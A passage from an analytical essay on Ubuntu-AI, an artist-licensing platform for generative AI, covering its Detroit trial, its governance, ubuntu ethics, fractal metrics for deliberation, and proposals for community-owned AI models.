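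The team also built a prototype AI tool for "upcycling", or turning waste into new products. An artisan uploads a picture of scraps and gets a picture of something to make from them. The Stamps School shows a hexagonal bag, a bag shaped like a geodesic dome and one shaped like a flower, all generated from the same fabric scraps. A student project at the UROP Symposium, *Iterative GUI Designs for the Progression of Artisanal Businesses*, worked on a simpler interface for Detroit artisans. The tool could help makers use their offcuts, but if it runs on a general image generator trained on pictures used without permission, it depends on the practice Ubuntu-AI was meant to replace.

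### Who controls Ubuntu-AI?

By September 2023, contributors could comment on each other's work. Nayebare and colleagues planned to add forums and then deliberation software, so that they could eventually hand over ownership and governance completely. They called the platform's democratic side relatively shallow. The later web version still describes the handover as a plan, and there is no evidence that it has happened. It is also unclear whether the site is still running.

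The researchers published the code, so anyone can build a similar platform, and they had already received a request for an African American version. They did not publish the data, which protects the artists from the kind of copying the project opposes. Keeping the data private also gives whoever holds it the power to license it, and until the handover that is presumably the team.

Any money from the platform currently goes to the artists, and none goes to nature, the first item in the critique. At OpenAI's demonstration day in September 2023, a speaker for the project argued that the value of an Ethiopian basket comes partly from its ecosystem, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023). The interim report suggests only that the platform might one day track the environmental effects of gathering craft materials.

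### Designed in Africa, made in Detroit

Selling baskets and cloth overseas would have been the simplest way to earn money from the platform, but Eglash didn't like the idea because shipping would take much of the profit and add to carbon emissions. He and his colleagues call the carbon footprint enormous but don't estimate it. They preferred to send designs instead of goods, and Eglash suggested the slogan "designed in Africa, made in Detroit".

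A University of Michigan research grant paid for a trial that would connect Ubuntu-AI with the Detroit artisans from Artisanal Futures. Six undergraduates were to work with six artisans who could use laser cutters or 3D printers. After some training in AI, they would develop products with African artists, using style transfer on designs licensed through Ubuntu-AI. They would also use AI to research which products might sell, then make them and market them on the Artisanal Futures website. The Stamps School describes most of this in the future tense and gives no sales figures.

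The Stamps School reports one early test, in which the researchers applied a licensed artwork, in a colorful style based on traditional Ethiopian art, to a photograph of one of their Detroit partners to create a portrait. This shows that an image could pass from the platform to a new work with a license attached. But the researchers were acting for the sellers and were also the customers, and the Stamps School doesn't mention a price or any license sold to an outsider.

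The Detroit plan is also in tension with the group's earlier work on kente, which tried to protect weavers from factory copies. Someone far away would again reproduce an African design by machine, though now with the artist's consent and for a fee. A painter might lose nothing, but a weaver may get most of her income and much of her satisfaction from weaving, which a license would move elsewhere or eliminate. To judge whether she gains, we would need to know how the fee compares with what she earns from a piece of cloth, and whether licensed products reduce demand for the original.

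Nayebare's dissertation research might help with part of this. The Stamps School reports that he has been interviewing artisans in Africa and the US about which parts of their work should stay strictly human and where they would welcome machines.

### An exception among the ten projects

Moats and Ganguly read the ten teams' reports and interviewed or emailed members of six teams, including Ubuntu-AI. They criticize the program for assuming that participation must scale up, take a single form, focus on a single general model, involve a representative sample of the public, reach consensus and produce abstract principles. Ubuntu-AI departed from several of these assumptions by working with a particular group on a particular use of AI, and by asking about the data and the business model instead of how a chatbot should talk.

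Moats and Ganguly also note that Ubuntu-AI was the only team that tried to work out how an affected community could have some ownership of what a model produces. This is high praise for the team's question but weaker evidence about the platform, because they examined documents and spoke to the researchers and did not survey the artists.

OpenAI seems to have seen the project differently. Its January 2024 review briefly summarized each project, but its lessons from the program mentioned Ubuntu-AI only in a passage on the difficulty of reaching people with poor access to technology. There OpenAI presented the payments as an incentive to participate, whereas Eglash's team considered them something the artists were owed. OpenAI then announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models' behavior, but its plans for the team did not mention paying for data. Several grant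 recipients told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI hadn't seemed very interested in the results.

### Refusing to take part

Some artists want nothing to do with generative AI, even for a fee. Ubuntu-AI doesn't obviously help them, because it tries to solve the double bind by making inclusion fairer. Moats and Ganguly warn that taking part in AI projects, even critical ones, can make the technology seem inevitable. They think people should be free to conclude that their community doesn't need AI.

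The team's own argument about copyright gives artists another reason to refuse. If AI can take over the market of the people it learned from, an artist who licenses her style may be helping to create a competitor, and a one-time payment of $100 would be poor compensation for that. If she agrees only because she fears being invisible, the payment gives her a better deal but does not make her choice much freer.

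Refusal also has a drawback for African artists, because without them AI will still answer questions about African art, using whatever Europeans and Americans have written about it. That might matter a lot to artists who depend on foreign buyers, but not to those with loyal local customers. The 400 contributors were willing to join on the terms offered, but it would also be useful to know how many artists the local organizations invited, how many declined, and why.

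## Who should govern AI, 2024–2026

Ubuntu-AI was meant to give one group of artists a say over AI that uses their work. In their 2024 paper on fractal scaling, Eglash and colleagues proposed multifractal governance, a way to govern AI in general. Communities would own and govern their own AI, while people everywhere would settle universal rights together. The proposal draws partly on ubuntu, which other scholars had already applied to AI ethics.

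### Ubuntu before Ubuntu-AI

In *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) called for a "relational ethics" of algorithms. Most researchers working on unfair algorithms were looking for technical fixes, but Birhane and Cummins wanted them to start from the people an algorithm harms most, even if another solution would benefit the majority. When working on prisons, for example, researchers would ask why a pattern of crime exists before building software to predict it. The paper does not mention ubuntu.

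Sabelo Mhlambi, founder of the technology company Bantucracy, made that connection in 2020, arguing that the harms of AI, especially of automated decisions, violate ubuntu's idea of what a person is (Berkman Klein Center, *From Rationality to Relationality*, 2020, a notice of his paper of that name). Much Western philosophy holds that reason makes someone a person. In ubuntu, according to Wright's account of Mhlambi's view in *Research summary* (2020), people become persons through how they treat their community, and they can lose that standing and regain it. Digital surveillance violates ubuntu because it takes away people's privacy and treats them as data points, cut off from everyone around them.

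Mhlambi was more practical in a 2021 interview with BU Today, *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* He wanted builders to involve the communities that would use their systems, and society to look at who gets venture capital and who learns the skills. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he accepted that a process that seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

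Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), lists ubuntu and Black feminism among several relational schools of thought. In a footnote, Birhane complains that a Linux operating system called Ubuntu had usurped a centuries-old word for "shallow tech sloganeering". Eglash's team used the word a year later. They have a better claim to it than the operating system does, since they cite Mhlambi and want buyers and artists to deal with each other directly. But Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers on AI often praise ubuntu without showing how it changes their analysis, and Nyamnjoh (2025) warns of tokenism.

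The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes a case from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz in which ubuntu does change the reasoning. Utilitarians object to poverty because it harms the poor, and Kantians because it leaves them less free to choose. On Metz's reading of ubuntu, poverty is unjust because the poor have nothing to give to others. By that standard, we should judge Ubuntu-AI's payments partly by whether artists can support their families and apprentices, which an average payment per artist doesn't measure. Still, generative justice already gives a reason to pay the artists, and the most distinctive thing ubuntu added was the planned lottery.

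### Whose harmony?

African relational ethics values sharing, reciprocity and care, but *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) also lists conformity among its values. Conformity is a problem for anyone the community treats badly. According to Afrika Techno Policy, Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) draw on African feminist ethics to argue that patriarchal interpretations of ubuntu can keep women marginalized. They point out that mining and electronic waste, both part of AI's supply chain, often displace or harm rural women who farm and care for families. If the men who gain from a mine speak for the village, they can present the mine as the village's choice and a woman who objects as a threat to harmony. Mensah and van Wynsberghe want to keep ubuntu but make it account for unequal power.

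This matters for Ubuntu-AI because artists can join only through a local organization. Suppose a textile guild lists the men who weave but not the women who dye the thread. The women could not join, and every payment to the men would widen the gap between them. A guild could also leave out a member who criticizes its leaders. A poor artist could not easily complain, since the same organization may handle her sales. These cases are hypothetical, but the design allows them. The platform could let several existing contributors vouch for someone whose local organization turns her away, though this would weaken the protection against fraud.

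### Global rights and local ownership

Community ownership of AI gives power to whoever speaks for the community, so Eglash and colleagues would put some matters beyond local control. For example, they think an AI asked whether education is harmful to women should answer "no" everywhere. But global rules alone would leave economic power with whoever owns the AI, so they also want local ownership.

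Eglash and colleagues find the same tension in the history of human rights. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association told the United Nations that moral systems were too diverse to support a universal list of rights. It feared that Western governments would impose their own morality, for instance by criminalizing homosexuality or requiring capitalist policies. The UN adopted its Universal Declaration of Human Rights a year later anyway. Eglash and colleagues think that campaigners for Indigenous people and workers now need both universal rights and respect for moral diversity.

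Eglash and colleagues compare this arrangement to a tree, whose trunk takes years to grow and hardly moves, while its twigs can snap off and regrow. Similarly, the US constitution is hard to change, state laws change more often, and local ordinances can change overnight. The drawback is that mistakes in the trunk last a long time, as slavery did until 1865. They reply that correction can start from below. In 1851 Boston abolitionists freed Shadrach Minkins, a man jailed under the fugitive slave law, and a local jury cleared the rescuers. But abolition also took a civil war, so the example gives little reason to expect that a bad global rule for AI would change quickly.

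More basically, the researchers don't say who decides which questions are universal. They suggest that the policies closest to human rights should have the widest reach and need the longest deliberation. That works for girls' education but not for, say, whether a company may train AI on a community's sacred designs, which could be a matter of universal rights or local custom. The researchers hope that global principles will "bubble up" from local organizations. But if many of those organizations excluded women, the principles might too, and global rights would give women little protection.

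### Wikipedia and worker-owned platforms

Eglash and colleagues use Wikipedia as evidence that local self-government and common rules can work together. Editors discuss each article on its own "talk" page, take on roles as they work, and develop policies for the whole site. The researchers cite measurements showing that Wikipedias in different languages have similar large-scale structures but differ in detail. The Polish and Italian versions branch less at small scales because their editors rely on standard templates.

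The researchers call such a system multifractal, meaning that its fractal dimension differs from one scale to another. Their model is a forest, whose pattern you can't get by enlarging one tree. The two levels still depend on each other, because diseased trees make the forest patchier.

Wikipedia is good evidence that volunteers can run a large project without managers assigning the work, but weaker evidence for community-owned AI. Its editors share a fairly clear goal, and anyone who dislikes the rules can leave, whereas people can't easily leave a job market that AI has changed. A charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, owns Wikipedia's servers, so one could conclude that self-government matters more than ownership.

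Eglash and colleagues ask whether a large company could get the same results as a worker-owned platform by letting its workers manage themselves. They answer that "flat" management often comes with insecure jobs and hostility to unions, and cite a report that cliques dominated the video game company Valve. Worker-owned platforms, by contrast, have less extractive work practices and have created openings for vulnerable gig workers. This comparison is lopsided because it sets one model's failures against the other's successes. The cooperatives also don't show that workers can own and run an AI model, which costs far more than a booking app.

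Ownership may still matter because a manager who lets staff organize their own day can also automate their jobs. In worker-owned systems, the workers would decide where to use AI and where to keep human control, according to UC Santa Cruz's notice of the January 2026 talk by Eglash and Audrey Bennett.

### Calculating a tree's fractal dimension

Eglash and colleagues wanted to measure whether a democratic process is healthy, and they took the idea from plants. A badly nourished tree has sparse branches and a low fractal dimension, while one with "witches' broom" disease sprouts dense tangles and has a high fractal dimension. A healthy tree's fractal dimension is in between. They think a society can likewise suffer from too much order or too little.

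In their worked example, the trunk is 1 unit long, and each branch splits into two that are 0.60 times as long. Volume scales with the cube of length, so each new branch has 0.60³, or about 0.22, of its parent's volume. The first two branches together have 0.44 of the trunk's volume, and the next four have 0.44², or about 0.19. After five splits, the 32 twigs together have less than 2 percent of the trunk's volume.

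The researchers then plot one point for each level on logarithmic axes. The horizontal axis shows 1 divided by the volume of a single branch, and the vertical axis shows the total volume of all branches at that level. With each split, the first number grows by a factor of 1/0.22 and the second shrinks by a factor of 0.44. The points therefore form a straight line:

slope = log 0.44 ÷ log (1/0.22) ≈ −0.54

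Dropping the minus sign gives the scaling exponent, β = 0.54. The researchers estimate the fractal dimension as (2 − β)/2 = (2 − 0.54)/2 = 0.73.

On this scale, a stem that shrank but never branched would score 0.5, and a tree with as much volume in its twigs as in its trunk would score 1. A tree with three branches per split would score about 0.86, and one with four would score about 0.95. The researchers' illustration shows the tree with three branches as healthy and the tree that scores 0.73 as too sparse.

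### Scoring a conversation

An online discussion also branches, because one comment can attract several replies, and each of those can attract more. To score a discussion, Eglash and colleagues give each comment a starting size of 1 and multiply it by 1.1 for every reply in the branch below it. A comment with four replies in its branch has a size of 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. They then plot the sizes as they did for the tree. Their example has a slope of −0.78, so its fractal dimension is (2 − 0.78)/2 = 0.61.

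They hope such scores could help moderators judge whether a discussion is still fruitful and when to sum it up or step in. But the conversation is hypothetical, and they chose the factor of 1.1 because it made the diagram easy to read. They acknowledge that a score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline from real conversations, and that everyone would have to use the same factor.

They are right that a consistent factor is enough for ranking conversations, because changing it moves the scores without changing their order. But their remark that this conversation is even sparser than the tree depends on the factor. With a factor of 1.04, the conversation would score about 0.77 and look bushier than the tree.

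The score also does not account for what people write, so fifty people trading insults can produce the same shape as fifty people solving a problem. The researchers note that all ten teams in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs program had to balance open discussion against reaching a decision, but they did not score any of the teams' conversations. Moats and Ganguly later described the metric without testing it. A useful test would be to score many real deliberations and check whether those near some middle value led to decisions that participants judged better.

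Even a reliable score would not show who is in charge. Eglash and colleagues warn against the "magic fix" of thinking a fractal structure makes a system democratic, since an authoritarian hierarchy can be self-similar too. An army, for example, has squads inside platoons inside companies. For Eglash and colleagues, the crucial difference is whether the structure grows from the bottom up or someone imposes it from above. This warning is sensible, but it means the fractal dimension can't measure the most important part of their theory.

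### Eglash on scale and consensus

Moats and Ganguly asked the grant teams whether a process that scales up must give up the benefits of a small, intimate one. Eglash rejected this trade-off and described a model in which many local discussions can each use their own procedure and feed into more central ones, as branches join a trunk. He thought participation might have to start locally and grow from there.

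He gave a similar answer about consensus, which he saw as one end of a spectrum with diversity of opinion at the other. He said participation should balance hearing everyone with producing results that people can act on.

These answers make more sense than forcing every community through one online vote, but the trade-off remains. A person or program has to condense a hundred local discussions into a few global rules and decide which disagreements to drop. Eglash and colleagues mention software that summarizes discussions in stages. Each stage makes the result easier to use but may also leave out a minority's views.

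### Who would hold the model?

Two documents from 2026 help make "community-owned AI" more specific. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, distinguish control over where artists' work is stored, how it circulates, and what happens when someone trains a model on it. They find that artists' groups have established the first two but not the third. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Knowledge Governance and Just AI* (2026) records proposals from a February workshop of African officials, AI developers and creators in South Africa. The report doesn't commit the participants to these proposals.

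Perry and colleagues illustrate the missing control with the Choral Data Trust, for which 15 British choirs helped create a dataset. The choirs agreed to the training, but they can't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition it was made for. Ubuntu-AI has the same weakness, because if an AI company buys access to the collection, the artists get money but the company keeps the model. That would be fairer than taking the pictures for free, but it falls short of the local ownership that multifractal governance calls for.

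Participants in the South African workshop gave governments a larger role, discussing "public AI" that would operate under public policies and answer to voters. Eglash distrusts state ownership, but he and his colleagues imagine laws that support "public AI" owned by communities, similar to the California law that lets cities and counties set up public banks. The two approaches could be combined if governments funded the AI and communities controlled it, but governments usually attach conditions to their funding.

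Withdrawing work from an AI model is harder than contributing it. Perry and colleagues describe the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed after a gallery dissolved in 2023. Each studio keeps its own archive, and members can withdraw their work, but not from a model that has already trained on it. Ubuntu-AI partly avoids this problem by using style transfer, since removing a picture prevents new uses of it. If a company had trained a model on the whole collection, removing the picture from the website would not change the model. The artist would need a contract requiring the company to retrain without the picture, and few companies would agree to that for one artist.

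Stronger rights for artists could also hurt African developers. The Centre on Knowledge Governance notes that Masakhane, a project on African languages, relied on fair use of a large set of translations to build its tools. Some participants therefore wanted strong rights over works that AI might replace in the market, and over secret or sacred knowledge, but free use for non-profit research and education. Another option is tiered pricing, which the Nwulite Obodo license uses for African language data. Ubuntu-AI could likewise charge OpenAI much more than a start-up in Kampala.

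None of these proposals fully resolves who would pay for computing. TRANSFER distributes a commission on sales each year, and its members vote every quarter on who looks after the archive, but storing files is much cheaper than training a large model. Perry and colleagues leave open what a small network could train on its own machines. They also warn that unpaid maintenance tends to fall to whoever can afford to do it. Workshop participants wanted African governments to jointly fund computing and combine it with private facilities. Eglash and colleagues suggest legal help, such as the advantage Los Angeles County gives worker-owned firms bidding for public contracts, but they don't estimate what community-owned AI would cost.

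The cheapest way for a community to control its own model is probably to adapt an existing open one, as Moats and Ganguly suggest, rather than train one from scratch. But the adapted model might depend on other artists' unpaid work.
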